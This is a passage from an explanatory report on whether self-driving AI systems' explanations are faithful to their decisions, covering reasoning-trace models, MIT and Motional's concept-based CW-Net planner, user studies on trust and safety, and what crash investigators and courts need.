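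The training did not improve every kind of agreement. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a trace named a direction and checked whether the path ended on that side. The path matched the trace in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for R1, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though the meaning of its words hardly affected its path.

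The Alpamayo figures may overstate the contradictions. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Bends caused similar errors in the monitors in *Drive the Thoughts*. AutoVLA's paths for left and right ended about seven metres apart, so many of them were probably turns at junctions, where the direction is obvious.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the words caused the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why with a formula for how such a model works. Slightly simplified, it is

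p(trace, path | scene) = p(trace | scene) × p(path | trace, scene)

The last term contains both the trace and the scene, so the model can plan from the scene and ignore the trace. Under their strictest definition of faithfulness, the scene may affect the path only through the trace, which makes the last term p(path | trace). A model that met this definition would always produce consistent traces, but a consistent trace does not prove that a model meets it, because the model may still have planned directly from the scene.

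Hardly any car could meet that definition in full. The words "turn right" do not specify the position of the kerb, so the planner also needs the images. A more realistic aim is for the words to determine which manoeuvre the car makes and the images to determine the exact path.

Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with and one without reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a stricter reward, which checks each step of the trace against the scene and the other steps as well as the path. This raised their faithfulness score by 4 per cent over training for agreement alone. The score measures consistency, so it can't show causation either. Their test with altered images comes closer to showing it. When they changed scenes in unusual ways,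 such as by adding or removing an obstruction, their model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model.

Another approach is to improve the training labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes both the path and the reasons from a conventional rule-based planner, whose software records which rules and safety checks determined its choice. The recorded reasons are therefore the planner's real ones, but a neural network trained on them could still learn to imitate the reasons and the paths separately.

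A model may also identify the right reasons without acting on them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what matters in a scene. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car may proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing would matter only if he stepped out, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than guessing. Models also had to plan a path for a changed scene, such as the same junction with a red light. Those that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship, but many of the planned paths changed either too much or hardly at all.

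### A lead for an investigator

An explanation that may be false can still save an investigator time, because it suggests what to erase from the camera images first. If the log contains no explanation, she has to choose among everything the cameras recorded. How the model produced the explanation matters little here, because she will test it. If it cites a plume, for example, she will accept that reason only if the car behaves differently when the plume is erased.

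Without that test, the sentence is weak evidence. Its weight depends on how much more often the model gives a reason when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the plume or something else caused the stop. Suppose also that the model would write "pedestrian" in 90 per cent of stops that such a shape caused, and in 60 per cent of stops that something else caused while the shape was in view. The chance that the plume was responsible is then

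0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

The trace has raised the chance only from 50 per cent. If the model gave that reason falsely in 10 per cent of such stops, the chance would rise to 90 per cent. These figures are invented. A court would need to know how often a particular kind of reason is false, but the published experiments instead measure how far paths move on average when someone edits the text or images.

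If the trace describes the car yielding but the path has it accelerating, the trace cannot be a full account of what the car did. A match is less informative because the model may have relied on the trace to produce the path, or both may have had the same cause, as in ORION.

To find out which, the investigator would have to rerun the model that was driving, using the same software version, images, speed readings and route. For a model with an Alpamayo-style decoder, she would also need the random numbers the decoder started from, because different ones can produce a different path from identical inputs. Manalu and colleagues matched those numbers in every comparison. An investigator can't do such a rerun if the vehicle stores only its sentences.

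## Can the explanation be made part of the decision?

Nvidia's Alpamayo models can plan a path from the camera images without using the reasons they have written. A designer can prevent this by making the explanation a step in the decision and having the planner work only from it. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built image classifiers this way and called them concept bottleneck models. One graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first estimating features that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, then calculating the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagreed with an estimate could correct it and get a new grade.

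Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops automated taxis, have adapted the idea to a planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and Nature published a revised paper in September 2026. The planner chooses a trajectory (a path and the speed along it) based on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", which a dashboard displays during the drive. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the planner's choice depends on these concepts.

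### Replacing the last layer

CW-Net fits onto a planner that engineers have already trained. Motional's had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving how to score possible trajectories. It does not receive camera images. The perception system gives it a description of the scene, s, that covers the road users, the map and the route, and the planner then works in four steps:

1. An encoder H turns the description into a list of numbers, h.
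2. A generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate τᵢ to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A reward layer R turns zᵢ into a single score, rᵢ, for how closely the candidate resembles human driving.

The car follows the candidate with the highest score. An engineer can read the score but not the numbers in zᵢ that led to it.

CW-Net removes the reward layer R and puts two new layers in its place. A classifier C turns zᵢ into cᵢ, a set of probabilities for the concepts. A new reward layer R′ then calculates the candidate's score from those probabilities:

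Original planner: rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

With CW-Net: r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The dashboard shows the probabilities for the winning candidate. In the paper's illustration they are 35 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle", 72 per cent for "close to another vehicle" and 12 per cent for "close to cyclist". They add up to more than 100 per cent because several concepts can apply at once.

Once the candidates exist, the scene can affect the choice between them only through the concept probabilities.

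### Learning the concepts and copying the planner

The researchers kept H, G and E fixed and trained only the two new layers. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they used 130 million scenes from self-driving cars, each labelled with several concepts. Many of these scenes are probably near-duplicates, because a car's surroundings change little from moment to moment.

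Training had two aims. The classifier had to give each scene the right concept labels, and Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss for this. Its usual form is

−(1 − p)ᵞ log p

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, and γ determines how far training discounts easy examples. With γ at 2, a common value, an example with p = 0.9 adds only 0.001 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds about 1.9. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the classifier gets wrong, which helps with rare concepts.

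The new reward layer also had to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. For this, the researchers used a cross-entropy loss, which in its standard form is

−log [ exp(r′ₘ) / (exp(r′₁) + … + exp(r′ₖ)) ]

where m is the candidate that the original planner chose. The loss is small when CW-Net scores that candidate well above the rest.

CW-Net learns to imitate the original planner, including its mistakes. The concepts explain CW-Net's choices exactly but the original planner's only approximately, which matters little if CW-Net drives the car.

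The researchers then compared the two planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with a simulator in which the planner controls the car. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every measure of driving by less than 1 per cent.

The classifier did much worse at recognising the concepts. Averaged over the concepts, it found 77 per cent of the scenes where a label applied, but only 23 per cent of the scenes it flagged had the label. Its mean accuracy was 54 per cent. Low precision is common for rare concepts, because false alarms can outnumber true cases even when the false alarm rate is low. Still, a safety driver who took each flag as a fact about the road would often be wrong. MIT News describes the concept recognition as accurate in a wide range of settings, which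 is hard to reconcile with these figures. The problem seems to have persisted in the later results, since The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* mentions classification errors in the supplement to the Nature paper.

### The traffic cone

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle and drove it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed a map of the detected objects, the planned trajectory in green and the concept percentages.

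At one spot the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. But the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability followed almost the same curves. On the paper's measure of the distance between curves, the two runs differed by 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for speed, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average.

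The driver had been wrong about the cone, and the display had given them a reason to doubt it. The explanation misdescribed the road, but Kenny and colleagues call it faithful because the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with stopped vehicles, and that match favoured stopping.

Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles those with a certain label, but not what in the scene produced the match. Their earlier prototype-wrapper network compared each situation with particular training examples, which an engineer could look up. They suggest combining the two systems, so that the display could name a concept and also show the recorded scenes most like the current one.

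The percentage on the dashboard depends on both the scene and the chosen trajectory, because E combines them before they reach the classifier. Most cars approaching a stopped vehicle slow down, so a trajectory that brakes may raise the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" just because it brakes. An engineer could check this by looking at the trajectories the planner rejected. If the concept also scored highly for trajectories that kept going, the planner had misclassified something in the scene as a stopped vehicle.

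### The parked cars

The car also kept stopping just before an area where passengers get in and out. The driver assumed the planner was responding to this area, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car drove off.

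This is reasonable evidence that the parked cars were holding up the automated car. But moving the automated car by hand also changed its position relative to the pick-up area and gave its planner, which was weak at starting from a stop, another attempt. A cleaner test would have been to move the parked cars and leave the automated one where it was.

The case is also poor evidence for causal faithfulness, because the researchers used a different version of CW-Net, which kept the original reward layer and ran the concept classifier beside it. The percentages on the dashboard therefore had no effect on the driving. They only described it, like the output of the network that Kim and colleagues trained in 2018 to describe another network's driving, so their agreement with the car's behaviour had to be tested separately.

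### The cyclist

In the third case, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, as everyone wanted. The probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent throughout, although it was natural to conclude from the stops that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

The driver gradually noticed this and became more cautious. In the early tests, the car had approached fast from far back. In a second round, the driver switched on self-driving from a standstill closer to the cyclist, which kept the speed low.

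Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit this one. The vehicle's separate rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and braked.

MIT News gives CW-Net's explanations slightly too much credit by attributing this discovery to them. A reading below 1 per cent could also have come from a poor concept classifier attached to a planner that handled cyclists well. The reading prompted the team to investigate, and the investigation found the cause. Elsewhere in the paper, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the low reading might come from too few training scenes with cyclists or from the focal loss. Fixing either problem would not help much if the planner receives no usable information about cyclists.

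The case also shows that the planner's concepts can cover only a small part of a vehicle. Tomov (2026) claims in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the work, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. But no concept had triggered the braking when the car stopped in front of the cyclist. The concepts explained a trajectory that the car did not follow. A passenger who wanted to know why the car stopped would have needed a message from the backup system, which CW-Net does not monitor.

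### Tests with other people

The track evidence comes from a driver who knew that the researchers were testing explanations and had one of them in the car. Kenny and colleagues therefore recreated the three cases online for 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each event, and the other received a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to read. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief.

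| Group | Average agreement with the mistaken belief | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net explanation | 3.37 | 1.63 |
| Generic explanation | 5.46 | 0.89 |

The difference is large, at 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the study measured whether people gave up a belief that the researchers knew to be wrong. Any explanation that names a different cause should have that effect, whether or not it is true. To measure how much the explanation's truth mattered, the researchers would have needed a third group that received a wrong concept, such as "close to cyclist" for the stop beside the cone.

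Later studies tested whether concept explanations help people predict what a car will do. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks. This is a harder test than a comparison with a generic explanation, because speed and steering also help people guess what a car will do next. The concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour in both studies, including during surprising events in the larger one.

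The 99-person study used recordings of a car that a person was driving on public roads, so the planner's concept scores cannot have caused the car's movements. The study can show that concepts help people anticipate what a car does, but not that they help by revealing the planner's reasons.

None of these studies measured whether safety drivers with the display have fewer crashes, or whether they take over sooner in an emergency.

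### How far the guarantee reaches

Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". This is true for one step of the decision. An engineer can set the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate, recalculate the scores and find out whether the planner would have chosen another trajectory. The calculation is small and gives an exact answer. To test driving models that write sentences, researchers have to edit the text and measure how far the path moves.

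The guarantee does not cover the candidates. The generator G proposes them before the classifier runs, and the concepts only affect which one is selected. If every candidate involves braking, the car brakes whatever the concept scores are. The dashboard could then show a concept with a sensible name even though the car braked for another reason.

The guarantee also does not make the concepts true. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that models of this kind generally fail to capture the causes at work in the world their data describe. In the case of the car that braked for steam, the perception system would have mistaken the steam for a pedestrian and passed that error to the planner. If the designers had included a concept for pedestrians, the display would have shown a pedestrian, which would have been faithful to the planner. The display also cannot show a reason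 that is not on the designers' list, and few designers would think to include steam.

### What a score can carry besides its label

A more difficult objection is that a concept's score can contain information beyond what its label means. When that information helps with the task, researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* sets two conditions for faithful explanations from a concept bottleneck. The model must detect the concepts properly, and their scores must be free of leakage.

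An invented example shows how it could happen in CW-Net. Suppose the original planner slows down for sharp bends, but the list has no concept for bends. CW-Net must still learn to slow down where the original planner does, and all it can use are the scores for the concepts it has. Training might then produce small differences in "approaching stopped vehicle", with a reward layer that prefers the candidate with the higher score:

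| Road ahead, with no vehicle on it | Score if the car keeps its speed | Score if it slows down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 12% | 10% | Keep speed |
| Sharp bend | 12% | 15% | Slow down |

The score does determine the choice, so the explanation is causally faithful in the narrow sense. But the dashboard would show 15 per cent, and a driver would conclude that the planner had found no stopped vehicle and had slowed for some other reason. The display would not show that the reason was the bend.

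Two features of CW-Net make leakage plausible. The researchers trained the classifier and the reward layer together, so training can reduce the total loss by adjusting the classifier's scores in ways that help to copy the planner, as long as this does not make the labelling too much worse. The reward layer also receives exact probabilities rather than a plain yes or no, and the decimals can carry extra information.

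It is also unclear how labels that describe a scene can rank trajectories. Every candidate at a given moment starts from the same scene, so a score that meant only that a stopped vehicle was ahead would be nearly the same for all of them. The reward layer needs scores that differ between candidates. Some differences are legitimate, because a trajectory that swerves towards a cyclist does bring the car closer to the cyclist. But such differences are probably not enough to keep every measure of driving within 1 per cent of the original planner's, particularly when the concepts have an average precision of 23 per cent. These figures are consistent with leakage but don't prove it, since an imprecise score can still be informative.

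Kenny and colleagues report no test that would rule out leakage. Researchers could test for it by rounding every probability to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. If the planner then chose much worse trajectories, it had been relying on more than whether each concept was present. Some of the loss might not be due to leakage, because "close" is a matter of degree. Researchers could also try to predict unrelated facts, such as the curvature of the road, from the concept scores alone. If they succeeded, the scores would contain information that their labels don't describe.

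Other designers of concept models have tried to limit leakage by cutting connections through which one concept could carry information about another. Some add a separate channel for whatever the concepts cannot express and penalise the model for using it. With such a channel, a car's dashboard could at least show how much of a decision the listed concepts accounted for.

### What an investigator could do with the scores

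The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept on their project page, according to The Rundown. They have tested it in only a few scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. The planner was an earlier experimental version, and Tomov, who works at Motional, says it had "notable gaps". Its mistakes on the track may therefore be a poor guide to the company's current vehicles.

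CW-Net may turn out to be more useful after a crash than before one, because an investigator has months to interpret its percentage scores, while a driver approaching a cyclist may have a second or two. Scores that the car saved as it decided, like a stored reasoning trace, are not affected by hindsight.

An investigator would need more than the dashboard's percentages, which cover only the winning trajectory. She would want every candidate trajectory, the scores for each, and a copy of the reward layer that was in use. With these she could recalculate the decision exactly and find which concepts determined it. If all the candidates braked, she would know to examine the generator instead of the concepts.

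Storage should not be an obstacle. California requires automated vehicles to preserve 30 seconds of sensor data. If a planner scored 100 candidates on 50 concepts ten times a second, at two bytes per score, the scores for those 30 seconds would take up about 3 megabytes, roughly as much as one phone photo.

She would also need records from the modules on either side of the planner. In the cyclist case, the perception system's list would include a cyclist, the concept score would be below 1 per cent, and the planned trajectory would run into the cyclist. From these entries, she would trace the problem to the planner within minutes. To explain why the car stopped, she would also need a log entry showing that the backup system had applied the brakes.

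## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

In the tests with the cyclist, CW-Net's display made the safety driver trust the car less. That was the right response, because the planner would have hit the cyclist. The display would have looked like a failure in a survey that measured only the driver's trust in the car.

Explanations can affect at least four things that researchers often conflate: understanding, trust, safe behaviour and blame. Someone who understands a car can say why it acted or predict what it will do next. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the car will serve her well when she is uncertain and could get hurt. Safe behaviour is what she does, such as watching the road or taking over in time. Blame is how she divides the fault when something goes wrong.

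An explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers received an explanation after the car had asked them to take over. The drivers felt that they understood the system better, but they did not trust it significantly more. People can also feel that they understand a car when they don't, so measuring their actual understanding takes a separate test, such as asking them to predict the car's next manoeuvre.

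### When more trust is a gain

More trust helps people only where the car is reliable enough to justify it. The NTSB attributed the two fatal BlueCruise crashes partly to drivers relying too much on the automation. An explanation that reassured those drivers could have increased the danger, even if it was accurate.

A hypothetical example shows why average trust is a poor measure of success. A car with a supervising driver meets 100 easy hazards and 100 difficult ones. Without the driver's help, it would fail at 2 of the easy ones and 40 of the difficult ones. For simplicity, she always succeeds when she takes over.

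| When the driver leaves a hazard to the car | Share of hazards left to the car | Failures nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, whatever the hazard | 50% | 21 |
| Always if it is easy, never if it is difficult | 50% | 2 |
| Always | 100% | 42 |

An explanation that taught the driver which hazards the car handles badly would prevent 19 of the 21 failures without making her rely on the car more often. One that only reassured her would double the failures, but would probably score higher in a survey about trust.

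### Telling a driver what the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages on 64 university students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard "Car is braking" just before the car braked. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both pieces of information in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

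Students who heard only that the car was braking strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues think that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the drivers still had to do. That would fit the result, but the experiment did not measure whether drivers felt less responsible.

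Drivers drove most safely when they heard both pieces of information, but they also felt worst then. They felt best when they heard only the reason. Hearing the reason also made them accept the system more, on an index that combined how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message gave drivers too much to process when they had to react.

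The evidence on safety is limited. Koo and colleagues recorded six aspects of the driving, and the messages made no significant difference to the other five: collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs and driving time. If six unrelated measures each have a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent. The groups were also small, with about 16 people each. The paper's full title refers to improving driver understanding, but the researchers did not test what the drivers understood.

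The results also apply to people who share the driving with a car. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no steering to neglect.

### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du and colleagues compared explanations given before and after an action. They put 32 people in a simulator built around a Nissan saloon that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking another route. The car gave no explanations on one drive, explained each action seven seconds beforehand on another, and explained each action within a second afterwards on another. On the remaining drive, it explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission.

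Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explaining afterwards did not measurably raise trust compared with giving no explanation, and neither did the two kinds of explanation averaged together. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between conditions. An earlier experiment by Koo and others had found that advance warnings reduced anxiety, but the drivers in that experiment were still partly in control of the car, which Du and colleagues suspect made unexplained braking more worrying.

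Asking for permission did not help as much as the researchers expected. On a questionnaire about qualities such as competence and reliability, people gave the car that asked permission lower trust scores than the car that explained and then acted. They also rated it as less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But when people ranked the four drives by trust, those two ranked about equally, so the result depends on how researchers ask about trust.

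DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* quotes Lionel Robert, one of Du's co-authors, as saying that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". That is a fair summary of their effect on trust during an hour in a simulator. But the participants had no crash or injury to make sense of, and the researchers did not test whether the late explanations helped them understand the car.

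The comparison is also flawed because the events differed between the drives. When the car explained itself beforehand, it slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for an approaching police car. When it explained itself afterwards, the events included a truck ahead that stopped abruptly. A sudden obstacle could easily reduce trust by itself, so timing may not account for the whole difference. Du and colleagues also conclude that people preferred the car that explained beforehand to the one that explained afterwards, but the significant differences they list are between the car that explained beforehand and the cars that stayed silent or asked permission.

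Even if earlier explanations are better, a car often cannot give seven seconds' notice. At the speed of Uber's SUV in Tempe, a car covers about 138 metres in that time, and the SUV's sensors first detected Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before impact. A car can announce a change of route well in advance, but it usually has to explain an emergency stop afterwards or not at all. The car therefore often cannot explain the events that most need explaining at the moment that did most for trust.

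### A good drive with a wrong explanation

The explanations in both experiments were true. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of false explanations when the driving is faultless. Online, 232 people watched 10- to 30-second videos of an automated car in the CARLA simulator. The car dealt with situations such as a pedestrian in the road, a flat tyre or another driver running a red light, and explained its actions aloud and on its dashboard.

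Each participant watched nine driving situations three times. The car drove the same way each time but gave a different explanation. When it braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. Another explanation described the braking correctly but gave a cyclist as the reason. The third got both the action and the reason wrong, saying that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

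| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues had removed three situations in which the car drove imperfectly, for instance by speeding, so they were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving as well as in the explanations. Among the videos in which the car announced a wrong action, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when that action would have caused an accident if carried out.

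Whether people were right to rate the driving lower after a wrong explanation depends on what produced the explanation. If the driving software itself mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, the wrong explanation reveals an error that could affect the driving another time, as wrong labels did in Tempe. If a separate program only comments on the driving, as LINGO-1 did, its mistakes are weak evidence about how well the car drives. A passenger usually can't know which kind of explanation she is getting.

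People were also less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered dangerous. At a given level of danger, they were more willing to rely on it in scenes that looked hard to drive, perhaps because they doubted their own ability. A wrong reason reduced comfort less in the more dangerous scenes, where people were already less comfortable.

The experiment's design may partly explain the size of these effects. People who watch the same clip three times with different explanations will notice contradictions more readily than a passenger who gets one explanation of one event. The participants' average age was under 24, and many were students. Because the car always explained itself, the experiment did not test whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

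The most important limit is that viewers could catch the errors, because the video showed the pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss an AI system's wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. The researchers wrote the explanations in this experiment themselves, so "accurate" meant true of the scene. They did not test plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the car's decision, which passengers would probably accept. The results therefore give manufacturers a motive to avoid explanations that passengers can see are false, which is much easier than making explanations faithful.

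### Outside the simulator

Kenny and colleagues, who ran CW-Net on public roads, note that earlier work on explanations and drivers' awareness of their situation had mostly taken place in simulators or controlled conditions. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may react differently in a real car. The team's user studies provide evidence that explanations help people predict a car's behaviour, which is a closer measure of understanding than ratings of trust or comfort.

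A car on the road would also need a way to detect when a passenger wants an explanation. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) found no significant link between passengers' visual patterns and their anxiety, so tracking a passenger's eyes for signs of worry may be a poor guide. They recommend explanation systems that adapt to what different people need to know, but a car that cannot detect who is anxious may have to wait for the passenger to ask.

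### Who is to blame after a crash?

Koo, Du and Kaufman and their colleagues did not ask anyone to assign blame for a crash, and their results on trust don't show how explanations affect blame. The same explanation could affect the two in opposite ways, because trust concerns future journeys and blame concerns past events. If the passenger in the steam example learns that the car mistook steam for a pedestrian, and that the manufacturer has corrected the fault, she may be happy to ride in it again. The same explanation gives the injured driver behind her good evidence that the car was defective.

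The circumstances after a real crash are also very different from those in the simulators. In the simulators, the car had harmed nobody, and the people who heard its explanation had nothing to gain by disbelieving it. After a crash, the explanation may come from a company that faces a lawsuit, as Cruise's account to regulators did, and the listener may have lost a relative.

Explanations could affect who gets blamed for a crash. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine were driving together. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers told participants who had erred. After a real crash, people depend on somebody's explanation for that, so an account that dwells on the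 driver's phone use might reduce the blame on the software, even if every statement in it is true. This remains a guess, because the experiments varied the mistakes and not the explanations.

To test directly how explanations affect people after a crash, researchers could describe the same crash to all participants and vary only the account that followed. Some participants would get no account, some a true one and some a false but plausible one. The account could come from the vehicle, the manufacturer or an independent investigator. The researchers would then have to ask separately about blame, compensation and willingness to ride in such a car. The false account would be essential because, if it reduced blame as much as the true one, explanations after a crash would be useful to a company whether or not they were faithful.

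### What courts need and passengers do not

In Koo's experiment, even a message as short as "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" made drivers uneasy, but an investigator wants far more detail. Patel (2026), in *ATTENTION TO CONTEXT IS WHAT xAI NEEDS*, interviewed 26 people with an interest in such systems, including legal experts. She asked what they would want to know about crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran into emergency vehicles. *Explanations for Lawyers* sets out a plan to study the kinds of explanation that lawyers need when they litigate over autonomous systems, including systems whose decision-making is largely hidden.

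More time does not necessarily produce a better explanation. The drivers in *NARRATE* gave longer explanations after the drive than during it, in part because the researchers did not ask again about events that a driver had already explained well on the road. The later interviews concentrated on the short answers and the events nobody had been able to discuss safely during the drive. The drivers explained 333 events both times, and comparing those pairs of explanations would be a better way to see what hindsight adds or changes.

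A court also needs to know how uncertain an explanation is. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which information about a car's uncertainty helped drivers understand its limits. A simple signal to take care may be enough for a driver, but a judge has to decide whether a fact is certain enough to make someone pay. A replay can be so sensitive to small errors that a report without a margin of error would mislead the court, as in the example of the stopped van.

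The people affected must also be able to dispute the explanation. In *2.8 Explainability*, their guidance for the car industry, Omeiza and Kunze connect accountability with being called to account, and consider existing rules too general about who should receive which explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) includes self-advocacy, or people using explanations to argue their own case, among the reasons for requiring them. A message such as "The vehicle stopped for a pedestrian" does little to help the injured driver argue her case. She needs the vehicle's records and an expert who can rerun the decision.

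Such an expert is expensive. The Conversation's *When self-driving cars crash, who’s responsible?* (2022) cites an Australian case about the hotel-booking website Trivago and its claim to give customers the best price. Technical experts and lawyers established how the company's algorithm worked, but this took close collaboration and deep expertise. According to the article, similar work on self-driving cars will probably be costly, and regulators could make it easier by requiring companies to document their systems properly. Someone with a neck injury may not be able to afford a case that a regulator can, and the manufacturer's lawyers will know this.

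In *Rethinking Explanations through the Law*, a doctoral thesis on automated vehicles in the European Union, Sanchi (2026) hopes that legal requirements for explainability will help make these vehicles accountable, transparent, safe and trustworthy. He does not want gaps in regulation to leave them opaque, dangerous and unpredictable.

The experiments give reason to doubt that these qualities occur together. In Koo's simulator, drivers who heard a true statement about what the car was doing drove worst, so more transparency did not bring more safety. Drivers were safest with the message they found least pleasant to hear. In Du's experiment, explaining after the action did not measurably increase trust, yet that is when a legal duty to explain a crash would usually apply. Kaufman's results suggest that if explanations are often wrong, requiring cars to give them could reduce people's confidence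 in a car that drives well.

None of this refutes Sanchi's case for accountability. A car is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever its passengers feel, and a law could help make cars trustworthy by exposing faults that manufacturers then have to repair. But the law would have to require explanations that outsiders can check and dispute, whereas the participants in these experiments could only listen and give a rating.

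## Who pays for this research, and what do they want from it?

To check a vehicle's explanation, an outside researcher needs the vehicle's logs, a copy of its software and sometimes the vehicle itself. Universities have few of these, so much of the research depends on companies that make automated vehicles or their software. Those companies could also lose money if an explanation shows that their vehicle was at fault.

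The MIT project that turned vehicle logs into explanations grew out of a grant from Toyota. On 4 September 2015, the company announced that it would spend about $50 million over five years, split equally between new research centres at MIT and Stanford. Gill Pratt, a former programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, joined Toyota to direct the work. Daniela Rus, the director of CSAIL, led the MIT centre, and the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li led the one at Stanford.

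Toyota (2015) said the immediate goal was to reduce deaths and injuries on the roads. At the press conference, its head of research and development, Kiyotaka Ise, also said that competition from other carmakers and technology companies was increasing, and that the collaboration would strengthen Toyota's computer science research. Toyota did not mention explanations in the announcement.

### A car with two drivers

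Toyota cared about explanation partly because of the kind of car it wanted. In most designs at the time, either a human had to be ready to take over or the software was always in control. According to MIT News' *CSAIL joins with Toyota on $25 million research center for autonomous cars*, Rus's researchers planned to start instead with a car in which the driver pays attention throughout and the software steps in to prevent an accident.

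Toyota has kept a similar aim since. Toyota (2019) described a system called Guardian that blends the driver's input with the machine's. RoboticsTomorrow's *Toyota Research Institute Showcases Latest AI-Assisted Driving Technology* (2023) reported that the company's driving researchers were working on safety systems for an engaged driver rather than robotaxis.

Sharing control makes it harder to establish who did what. Suppose a driver steers sharply right to avoid a dog, and the software reduces the steering and adds some braking. The car then follows a path that neither the driver nor the software determined alone. If it hits a parked van, the driver can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the driver, and a record of the car's speed will not settle the argument. Sussman and Kagal wanted explanations that showed how the human and mechanical parts each contributed. In Gilpin's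 simulated skid, the log did not show how the car had combined those contributions.

Li said in the Stanford News article *Stanford, Toyota to collaborate on AI research effort* that the first cars with AI would work as partners with their drivers, and that people would trust the technology only if car and driver could share control carefully and comfortably.

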